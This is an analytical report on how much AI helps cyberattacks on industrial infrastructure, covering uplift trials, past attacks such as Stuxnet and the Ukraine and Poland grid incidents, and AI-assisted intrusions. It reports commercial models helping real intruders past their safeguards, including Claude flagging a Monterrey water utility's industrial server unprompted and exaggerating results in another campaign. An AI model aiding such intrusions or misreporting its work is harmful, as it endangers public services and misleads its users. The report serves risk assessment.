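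Uplift on office networks may be a poor guide to uplift on industrial ones. In biology, the large gain on computer-based tasks did not carry over to physical work. A trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant uplift on its main measure and only a modest benefit on intermediate steps. The drop might be smaller for industrial attacks, because an agent can send commands to a controller over a network, whereas a chatbot can't do physical lab work. But a novice with an agent would still need to know what the command will do to the process, and a trial on a company network doesn't test whether the agent can supply that knowledge. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, which for infrastructure would mean testing people on tasks that involve the plant itself.

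### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit the people they are most worried about. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. One expert working on a cyber study worried about whether the tasks resembled the real world: "if it’s not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that’s given?"

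Volunteers differ from real attackers, so these trials could overstate or understate how much AI helps attackers. The participants in Yu's trial earned about $150 for eight hours' work and risked nothing. A real attacker may spend months on one target, or try hundreds and keep the easiest. That persistence would raise the success rate both with and without AI, so it is hard to know whether the difference between the two would grow or shrink. Neither trial included highly skilled state teams. The top scorers were the closest to them in skill, and their results give little reason to expect that AI would greatly increase such teams' chance of success. AI might save these teams time, but an eight-hour trial with a fixed task measures that badly.

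Participants' skill with AI also affects the results. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov's team that a person who has never used a chatbot may get little from it in a trial but much more after six months of practice. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they will do after using it for a few years. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the latter, but a trial measures only how well users do today.

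### A baseline that keeps moving

In both cyber trials, the control group had no AI, so the comparison measures the overall effect of AI. A trial meant to measure what one more model would add should give its control group the best model that is already free.

That comparison is the most relevant to a release decision, but it needs a far bigger trial because the expected difference is smaller. If a new model raised the share of people who reach the internal systems from the 65% in Yu's trial to 75%, a trial would need about 325 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with the 20 that were enough to show the effect of having an agent at all.

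Keeping a control group away from AI is also getting harder. One of Paskov's interviewees expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't obtain the drug. If a fifth of the control group secretly used the same model with the same benefit, a true uplift of 20 points would appear as 16. Researchers can block websites or record screens, as Yu's team did, but they have less control over the model itself. During the cyber study that Paskov and colleagues discuss, the model began refusing more requests after an update, so people who took part later would have received different help.

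By the time a trial is published, its models are usually out of date. RAND's first study used chatbots from August 2025 and was published about nine months later. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it roughly quadrupled before the study came out. As recently as November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

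The biology trial with 153 novices has become dated in a similar way. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed its transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Newer models were more accurate. The weakness of the mid-2025 models therefore partly explains the disappointing result, which had seemed to show that novices lacked hands-on skill that no chatbot could give them.

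Results from a control group without AI stay valid much longer than results from the group with it. Researchers could run the control group once, keep the tasks private and recruit new people only to test each new model. They would lose some of the protection of random assignment, since later recruits might differ from earlier ones. With an effect as large as the one in Yu's trial, that loss would be acceptable in exchange for results that still apply to the models people are using.

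## What past attacks on industrial systems required

Governments and companies have investigated real attacks on industrial systems since 2010, but nobody has run a controlled trial of an attack on a working plant. The investigations suggest that breaking into computers was seldom the hardest part of causing lasting physical damage. Switching equipment off for a few hours has been much easier than causing such damage.

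### Attempts at lasting damage

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it together, though neither has admitted responsibility. The security company Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Symantec later found signs that development had begun by 2005, so six months is probably too low. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had rehearsed the attack on similar centrifuges, which few other attackers could have obtained. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Iran replaced them and continued enriching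 uranium.

In December 2016, attackers shut down a substation near Kyiv, cutting power to part of the city for about an hour until staff restored it by hand. Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also intended to cause lasting damage to equipment but failed because of their own mistakes.

The following year, attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. In 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute, alleging that the attackers wanted to be able to cause physical damage. Instead, their program caused a fault, and the safety system twice shut the plant down automatically. According to the security company FireEye, the attackers had spent almost a year in the victim's networks before they reached the safety system.

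A state was apparently behind each of the three attempts, and preparation took months or years. Two seem to have failed at the last stage, when the attackers controlled industrial equipment but could not produce the physical effect they wanted.

### Attacks that only switched things off

On 23 December 2015, a year before the Kyiv attack, about 225,000 Ukrainian customers lost power. SANS, a training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, found in a joint study that attackers had hit three regional companies. The attackers had studied the networks for about six months and then struck within 30 minutes of one another, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. They knew enough about the grid to cut the power but did not keep it off for long.

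CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, reports in *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* that staff restored supply after several hours and had to do so manually at the substations. Two months later, the three companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a US government statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016). The attack therefore disrupted the companies for much longer than the blackout lasted.

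The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 had even less effect on customers. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that provides heat to nearly half a million people. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team. At the heat plant, security software stopped a destructive program that had already started on more than 100 computers.

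The attackers stopped machinery only at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down there, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Staff began restoring the equipment about two hours after the attackers started work that morning, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff used backups of the control programs, and nobody lost heat.

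A senior minister said the Polish attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The threat to heating was probably more serious, since the attackers had spent a long time inside the larger plant's network and the weather was freezing.

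Attacks on small American water utilities needed even less preparation. Starting in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 industrial devices in the US, some of them at water utilities, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers could reach the devices from the internet, so they did not have to break into an office network first. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says that similar intrusions forced some utilities to run their equipment by hand temporarily.

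In a larger wave of attacks in July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 water systems in at least 12 states, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, the well and treatment plant stopped for several hours, and residents had only the water already in the tower. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, kept its system running throughout. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that water quality did not suffer in either city.

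An attack that is minor for the country can still be serious for a town. CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, but it also reported that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and that some ran on manual control for a sustained period. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists loss of pressure and flooding.

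| Attack | Attacker | Time from entry to effect | Was there a physical effect? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably the US and Israel | Probably months, after years of preparation | Yes, damage to about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | About six months | Yes, a blackout of several hours | Manual switching |
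| Ukraine, 2016 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | Probably months | A blackout of about an hour, but apparently not the intended damage | Manual switching |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Russian state institute, according to US prosecutors | Almost a year to reach the safety system | Shutdowns, but not the alleged aim of damage | Safety system stopped the plant |
| US water utilities, 2023 | Group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | No general figure, but few obstacles | Yes, limited disruption | Temporary manual operation |
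| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Not officially named for this plant | 11 days | A short stoppage, with no loss of heat | Resets and backups |

The names in the second column are less certain than the dates. Dragos and the security company ESET first linked the Polish attacks to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska disputed this, and in July 2026 the UK and the EU blamed a different Russian service, the FSB, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely source of the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). But at the end of July the FBI had not publicly named a culprit.

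### What limited the attackers

In a 2015 paper for SANS, Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee divided industrial attacks into two stages. In the first, the attackers break in and gather information. In the second, they develop and test an attack that will work on that particular plant. An intrusion into a company can end after the first stage, once the attackers have the data they wanted. Engineered damage also needs the second stage, which requires process knowledge and rehearsal.

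Process knowledge means knowing how a particular site's equipment, safety system and operators will behave. The builders of Stuxnet evidently had it. The attackers in Saudi Arabia were skilled enough to reach a safety system, but they triggered the shutdowns it was designed to perform. This may have been an ordinary programming error rather than a misunderstanding of the plant. Either way, they had not caught the mistake in testing before it affected the victim's equipment.

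Access was a serious obstacle in most of these cases, but hardly an obstacle for the exposed water systems. Stengle and Tucker point out that local utilities often lack the money and expertise to secure their systems. How hard it is to gain access therefore depends on which victims the attacker will accept. An attacker who wants to stop one particular refinery faces a harder task than one who would settle for any small waterworks.

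The need to coordinate across sites limited attacks that aimed for a wide effect. The attackers who targeted Ukraine had to be ready at three companies at once, and those who targeted Poland at more than 30 sites. Each extra site adds another chance of discovery before the chosen day. The attackers in Poland also had to stay hidden for months. At the larger plant, investigators found traces of an intruder dating from between March and May 2025, at least seven months before the attempted destruction, although they could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible throughout.

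These requirements also conflict with one another. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that making a cyber operation faster, more damaging or easier to control usually weakens it in the other two respects. More time inside a network lets intruders learn more about it but also gives defenders longer to find them. The American water attacks fit this argument because they were quick but mostly had small effects. Stuxnet fits it too, since it was powerful and fairly precise but slow.

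The last requirement is willingness to accept the consequences. An attack on a power station in winter might kill people, and the victim's government might retaliate. An intelligence agency that uses its access for sabotage also gives up that access, since the victim will then look for intruders.

A CTF mainly tests part of one of these six requirements, access. An industrial CTF can also test general knowledge of the equipment, but not knowledge of a particular plant. Most CTFs have no defenders to avoid, and none tests whether the attacker could rehearse on the right machinery, coordinate with other teams or accept the consequences. Even a perfect score would therefore leave untested most of what decided whether the attacks in the table succeeded.

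An attack can take less work than the length of the intrusion suggests. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that investigators found recorded activity at the smaller Polish plant on only a few of the 11 days, and that the final attack lasted less than five hours. The intruders may have been waiting for the day of the other attacks. If so, a model that did the technical work ten times faster would not have made the attack happen much sooner. The six months before the 2015 blackout probably also included some waiting, so it would be wrong to compare them directly with the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on AISI's hardened network.

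### Why uplift may differ between damage and disruption

AI has much more room to improve a group's chance of causing engineered damage than its chance of disrupting exposed devices. If a group can already disrupt 80% of the exposed devices it tries, even a perfect model can raise its chance of success by only 20 percentage points. If the same group has a 1% chance of causing engineered damage at a refinery, it has 99 points left to gain. But a model that helps only with the break-in will add few of those points, because the group would still need to know the process and avoid the safety system, like the novices in the invented example at the start of this report.

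For crude disruption, an AI model is more likely to change the number of attacks than the chance that each one succeeds. People with little skill might try what only a few groups have tried so far, and existing groups might handle more targets. The effect is limited because the attackers in July 2026 had already reached more than 100 systems in a month, and the number of exposed devices is finite. A model might help least where attackers already have easy access and enough people to use it.

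The harm from each disruption also depends on factors other than the attacker's skill. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* credits stored water, quick operators and manual procedures with limiting the damage, but calls the margin narrow. Those defences work equally well whether a person or an AI agent stopped the pumps, but only for a limited time. A water tower eventually runs dry, and the FBI warned that a loss of pressure could let untreated ground water seep into the pipes.

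The line between disruption and damage is also less clear than it was in 2023. At one American victim in 2026, the FBI found that attackers had overridden instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Its advisory also describes changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. The attackers made these changes through devices exposed to the internet, so attacks on such devices can remove safety protections as well as interrupt operations. The advisory mentions no resulting injuries or destroyed equipment, and disabling a protection doesn't by itself cause an accident.

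### Attacks missing from the record

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and investigators know only about the attacks that somebody recognised. The attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly went unrecognised. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the operators assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The intruders had destroyed much of the evidence, and the staff unintentionally erased more when they reset the controllers. Investigators could reconstruct the intruders' route only because one device had kept its logs.

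On an ordinary day, the same stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's error. Other attacks have probably been mistaken for errors, especially at small sites with no security staff. Many failed attempts must also be missing from the record, because a company that blocks an intruder early may never learn what the intruder wanted. The attacks mistaken for errors make sabotage look rarer than it is, and the missing failures make it look more likely to succeed. Governments also put more effort into investigating a blackout than a stopped pump, so the well-documented attacks are probably more elaborate than the typical one.

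A small number of events also makes it hard to notice a change. Suppose engineered attacks happen independently, at an average rate of one every three years, and AI doubles the rate. The chance of a year without any is

e^(−1/3) = 0.72 before the change, and e^(−2/3) = 0.51 after it

A year with no destructive attacks would be more likely than not at either rate. Even three such years in a row would be fairly weak evidence that the rate hadn't risen, since the chance of that is 37% at the old rate and 14% at the new one. The absence of a wave of destructive attacks in 2026 therefore can't show that AI has made no difference.

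Nearly all of the recorded attacks also happened before AI agents could carry out long intrusions by themselves, although a language model probably wrote one piece of the destructive code in the Polish attacks. The obstacles that past attackers faced may therefore not all limit attackers who use AI. A shortage of technical specialists may matter less as models improve, but better models may do nothing to reduce a government's fear of retaliation. Stuxnet is a poor guide to how many programmers a similar project would need today, but its builders also needed to know how the centrifuges would respond, and more programmers would not have removed that need.

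### Skill or motive

The small number of destructive attacks may reflect a lack of motive as much as a lack of skill. Several states have had teams capable of serious sabotage for years, but few such attacks by them are publicly known. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the complexity of these attacks favours strong states over weak ones, and that strong states have other reasons for restraint. If a state can already attack but chooses not to, a better AI model barely improves its chance of success, but could still affect its decision by making attacks cheaper or harder to trace.

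The timing of the attacks on American water systems suggests that motive mattered. Iran-based groups targeted water systems after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, according to the AWWA, an association of water utilities. The FBI and its partner agencies think the escalation in 2026 was likely a response to hostilities between Iran and the US and Israel. Easily reachable devices were also available in the years between. A sudden gain in skill would not explain why the attacks twice followed a war, though the attackers may also have improved. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) describes the July wave as "months in the making."

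Deterrence is harder to observe, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no trace. Punishment has been slow and may be too weak to deter an intelligence officer. More than six months after the Polish attacks, the EU and the UK sanctioned over 30 people and organisations, many of which had no direct part in the sabotage. The US charged Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts four to five years after the events, but could not arrest them. But the risk of a military response could explain why even hostile states have mostly avoided attacks that kill people.

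A model would make the most difference to a group that wants to cause serious damage and lacks only the skill to do it. The public record can't show how many such groups exist, because most would never have got far enough for anyone to investigate.

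## Who attacks infrastructure and how they have used AI

Infrastructure attackers range from beginners to military units. Security specialists usually picture them as a pyramid, with many novices and activists at the bottom, fewer capable criminals above them and a few state teams at the top. This is probably right, but nobody seems to have published a count of attackers by skill, and the closest figures measure something else.

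### How many attackers there are of each kind

In its review of 2024, Dragos said it was following 23 groups that target industrial organisations, nine of which were active that year. It also counted 80 ransomware gangs that had attacked industrial companies. These gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment. Dragos doesn't link the groups it follows to governments, but other investigators have tied several of the 23 to states.

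According to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. It rated 18 of them "highly significant". These ratings measure severity, which is a poor guide to an attacker's skill. An amateur can shut down a badly protected waterworks, while a state team quietly preparing for sabotage may cause no visible incident.

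The evidence on novices and activists consists only of individual examples. A pro-Russian activist group claimed responsibility after water tanks overflowed in two small Texas towns in January 2024. Six months later, the US Treasury sanctioned two members of the group and said the group's lack of technical sophistication had helped to prevent major damage. But the categories of attacker overlap. The group that compromised American water devices in 2023 presented itself as activists, although US agencies link it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

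Even the number of victims is often unclear. In the 2026 wave of attacks on American water systems, the FBI first counted seven affected states, and the figure rose to 12 within days. In late August, CISA reported that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July, which SecureWorld notes was the first federal estimate of the wave's size. That estimate counts targeted systems, whether or not attackers disrupted them.

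### What help means to each group

A model's help means something different to each group because different things hold them back.

| Attackers | What usually holds them back | What AI is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Novices and activists | Skill | Attacks they could not carry out before, and more people trying |
| Criminal gangs | Working time | Speed and the number of victims |
| State teams | Scarce specialists and political restraint | Speed, the number of operations at once and perhaps new methods |

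For a gang, the gain in speed is smaller than the model's own speed suggests. Suppose technical work takes 60% of the time that a gang spends on each victim, and choosing victims, negotiating and moving money take the rest. If a model makes the technical work ten times faster, the time per victim falls to

0.4 + 0.6 / 10 = 0.46

of what it was. The gang can then attack about 2.2 times as many victims. Even an infinitely fast model would raise that only to 2.5, unless it also helped with the other work.

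A criminal gang can interrupt an essential service without understanding industrial equipment. In 2021, the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast shut it down after ransomware hit its office computers. Results from simulated company networks are more relevant to this kind of attack than to one that aims to control a physical process.

Skilled people may also gain more than beginners from some uses of AI. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI tools used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" make it more likely that attackers will find and use software flaws on a large scale (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. If so, a state that has avoided sabotage for political reasons will probably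 use faster tools mainly to spy more.

### Google's 12,000 attempts

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, to try to work out which parts of an attack AI would make cheaper. The analysis was for their framework that separates capability uplift from throughput uplift.

An instance of AI use is much less than an attack. Examples include using AI to read about published flaws, invent profiles for fake companies, make fraudulent emails more persuasive and search stolen documents for sensitive ones. One of the main sources recorded how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini models, so beginners whom Google had never identified would rarely appear in it.

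The researchers used these records, other incident databases and expert advice to choose seven typical attack chains, including fraudulent emails, malicious software and attacks through previously unknown flaws. None is specific to industrial systems, although they give Stuxnet as an example of the last type. They chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Because they left out attacks where they expected AI to help little, the seven chains can't show how much AI helps with attacks in general.

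They compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. The basket is the set of attack chains, and the price is the time, effort and knowledge that each stage takes. To find the most demanding stages, they used timelines of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others in past cases. A stage's share of the total limits how much AI can save by making that stage easier. If a stage accounts for 40% of the total, halving it reduces the total by 20%, but halving a stage that accounts for 5% reduces it by only 2.5%.

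The last step was to test an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on skills that matter at the resource-intensive stages. The model solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges.

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection and similar tasks (40%), followed by writing malicious software (30%), gathering information (11.1%) and exploiting flaws (6.25%). These rates match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, or 11 of 50 in total. If those are the actual counts, the two lowest rates each depend on a single solved challenge.

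Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them operate at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That was reasonable for a model that could issue only 30 commands per challenge and often got the syntax wrong, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study's ranking of skills no longer holds either, since overall capability rose sharply in Irregular's autumn tests while evasion hardly improved. The study also measured success rates on challenges, not costs, so its estimates of where AI would save attackers money were informed guesses.

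By November 2025, some attackers were giving AI much more of the work. That month, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people mainly chose targets and approved important decisions. Some of Claude's results were exaggerated, so the attackers had to check them.

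### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented case of AI use against an industrial target comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered many of the files from the operation and asked Dragos to examine the ones about one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

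The attacker used commercial models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran most of the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. One of Claude's programs was 17,000 lines long, and Claude repaired and extended it during the operation as parts of it failed. The models' safeguards evidently did not stop them from helping.

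In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office and the industrial equipment, recognised its purpose and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems, as WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, points out in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

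Claude then tried and failed to get into the server's control interface. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or learned anything about how the plant was operating.

The case shows most clearly that a model can draw an intruder's attention to a plant. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, and someone looking for data might have ignored the server. AI could therefore lead to more attempts on plants even if it never makes any one attempt more likely to work. Suppose 100 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, and five of them notice a route towards the plant and try it. If a model pointed out the route to all 100 and they all tried it, the number of attempts would rise from 5 to 100.

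The time Claude saved is less certain. Dragos estimates that it cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, but nobody timed the same attacker working without it. Dragos also found that the tools relied on publicly known methods. A competent intruder could perhaps have used existing software instead of a new 17,000-line program. If so, the length of Claude's code is a poor measure of its value.

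The failure doesn't show that Claude gave the attacker no uplift. Even a method that works nine times out of ten sometimes fails, and Dragos had only one attempt to study. The recovered scripts also don't show what the attacker could have done without Claude. An experienced hacker could probably have broken into the office network anyway, with Claude mostly saving them time, but for a beginner, Claude may have made the entire intrusion possible.

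Claude's suggestion may even have hurt the attacker, who wanted data and got none from the attempt on the industrial server. The attempt also involved many automated logins, which a utility with better monitoring might have noticed in time to save its data.

Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that plants need more monitoring. It also calls the route that Claude worked out "viable", although the attempt failed. But it reached other conclusions that do not help its sales. It judged that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and said it was not seeing AI attack such systems by itself. Those conclusions date from May 2026, before most of the progress on cyber ranges.

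### Controllers and the Texas reports

In Monterrey, Claude suggested the industrial target. By August, US agencies were reporting attackers who were looking for industrial controllers from the start. The US signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), announced a joint warning that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to survey American controllers and develop ways to attack them. The affected sectors included energy, water, chemicals and food production. The agencies did not identify the attackers. They called the campaign an "active threat" and an "evolution" in capabilities, as Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

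The warning is good evidence that attackers use AI when preparing attacks on industrial equipment, but weaker evidence that AI lets them do more than they could without it. The agencies said that disruption, accidents and damaged equipment could follow, but did not report that the AI-written scripts had caused any. Programmers of every kind now use AI to write code, so finding AI-written code in an attacker's tools doesn't show that the attacker could not have written it alone.

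The warning came within weeks of the wave of attacks on American water systems, but the evidence connecting the two is thin, especially for Texas. *Water Systems In Five More States Hit By Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 4 August by the Houston radio station KPRC AM 950, puts the number of affected states at 12. It names Minnesota, Michigan and South Dakota, but not Texas, and doesn't mention AI in its account of the attacks. The page carries the keyword "ai-assisted", but that seems to describe how the article was written.

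Texas authorities took the threat seriously, but the sources cited here do not establish that the summer's attackers hit a Texas utility or that they used AI. *2026 Fourth Quarter DWAWG Content* (2026), from the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, lists an FBI alert dated 8 August on attacks against water utilities. WaterTechOnline's *Texas launches cyber defense for Texas water supply* (2026) reports that by 1 September the governor and the White House's cyber director had started a programme of free cyber defence for water utilities. A state can pass on a national alert and strengthen its defences without having been attacked. The overflowing tanks of 2024 are a better-supported example of an attack in Texas, and that happened when AI agents could do very little hacking.

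AI may still have played a part in the wider wave. Attackers could have used it to find exposed devices or write scripts, and the utilities would have had no way to tell. But they did not need it, because similar attacks had worked in 2023, when the devices were just as easy to reach. The number of victims therefore doesn't measure how much AI helped.

### Whether AI-assisted attacks are increasing

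In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers fixed flaws at record rates over the summer, but by September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). As of 3 November, experts had still not seen the exploitation of flaws rise to match the number being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

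Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent software designed for authorised security tests. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, so attackers with very different skills now use the same software.

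The November statement may be consistent with the earlier ones, because they are about different things. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, and the number that involve AI rises from 50 to 200 while the total stays the same. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but only because existing attackers have changed their tools. To show that AI is causing more attacks, the NCSC would also need to show that the total had risen by more than it would have without AI. Martin's article gives no figures for AI-assisted attacks or for the total.

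The NCSC judged that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. But it also wrote that the tools contributed to "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. Both can be true if the tools let attackers do familiar things more often and more reliably, which is mostly throughput uplift in Rodriguez and colleagues' terms. The typical attacker is also not a beginner, and a tool that gives an experienced criminal no new capability may well give one to someone who could not break into anything before.

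More thorough searching for weaknesses could matter a lot to infrastructure operators. The NCSC says AI can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. It also says good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many plants can't follow that advice quickly, because they can rarely update their equipment.

David Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that AI currently suits attackers better than defenders, because an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender's tool works on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. This seems right for office networks and perhaps even more so for industrial ones, where a defender's mistake can stop production. But the attacker's advantage is smaller at the last stage of an industrial attack. A change to a controller often has no lasting physical effect,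 as in *PLCBench*, and a real attacker might not be able to tell from a distance whether it had one.

### Why the record is biased

Agencies can count only the attacks that someone notices, so their counts may overstate AI's share if, as the NCSC says, current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect. Suppose AI is involved in 20 of every 100 attacks, and defenders notice 80% of those but 40% of the others. They will see 16 attacks with AI and 32 without it, so AI will appear to be involved in a third of attacks instead of a fifth. If attackers later switch to quieter tools, the apparent share could fall while the real share rises.

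The opposite error, missing AI use that did occur, is also likely, because an attacker who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the commands personally may leave no sign of AI on the victim's network. Investigators know so much about Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's files, which rarely happens. Some AI intrusions involved no criminals. Martin notes that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Including such accidents in a count of AI intrusions would exaggerate how much criminals use the technology.

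AI companies can often see conversations that investigators can't, but only those of their own users. In the Mexican case, the attacker divided the work between two companies, so each company's records would have held only part of the operation. No company can monitor an open model that attackers run on their own computers. If a company bans attackers and they switch to an open model, the company's figures will show less misuse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

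Security companies have different blind spots, and they have products to sell. In April 2026, Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, published *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which reported that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. The report surveyed more than 1,500 people about their impressions and did not count incidents. Respondents may also have been thinking of fraudulent emails, which AI had made easier to write long before it could run an intrusion. The survey therefore doesn't refute reports five months later that attacks had not risen as sharply as software fixes.

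In November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* said that AI-enabled threats to operational technology were "no longer hypothetical". The August warning supports that claim. But the coalition is an industry group, and it based the report and its 18 policy recommendations on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The participants may well understand the problem better than outsiders do, though their agreement is not evidence of any new incidents.

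The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Because it has these sources and less to sell, its judgement of a marked rise is more credible than a vendor's survey, although outsiders can't check the classified intelligence. Its view also depends on which victims report to it.

Attribution is the most serious gap in estimating uplift. According to KPRC AM 950, President Trump dismissed the suspicion that Iran was behind the summer's water attacks and blamed Minnesota's leaders. Investigators have also not publicly identified the Monterrey attacker or the people behind the AI-written scripts for controllers. In both of these industrial cases, nobody outside the operation can say how skilled the attacker was before using AI, so there is no known baseline.

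## Expert estimates and official risk ratings

Incident records don't show what the same attackers could have done without AI, so any estimate of AI's effect on the risk to infrastructure has to rely partly on judgement. Some researchers ask experts for numerical estimates, AI companies sort their models into risk levels, and government agencies publish forecasts. Much of this work uses test results, but it also requires assumptions about attackers and victims that no test has measured.

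### From a solved task to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to turn a CTF score into a probability. In the scenario, a criminal gang attacks a large company. Experts considered only one stage of the attack, creating and installing malicious software, and assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of completing this stage without AI at 25%.

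The researchers chose five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could reliably solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the gang's chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make an estimate alone, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half to revise the estimate.

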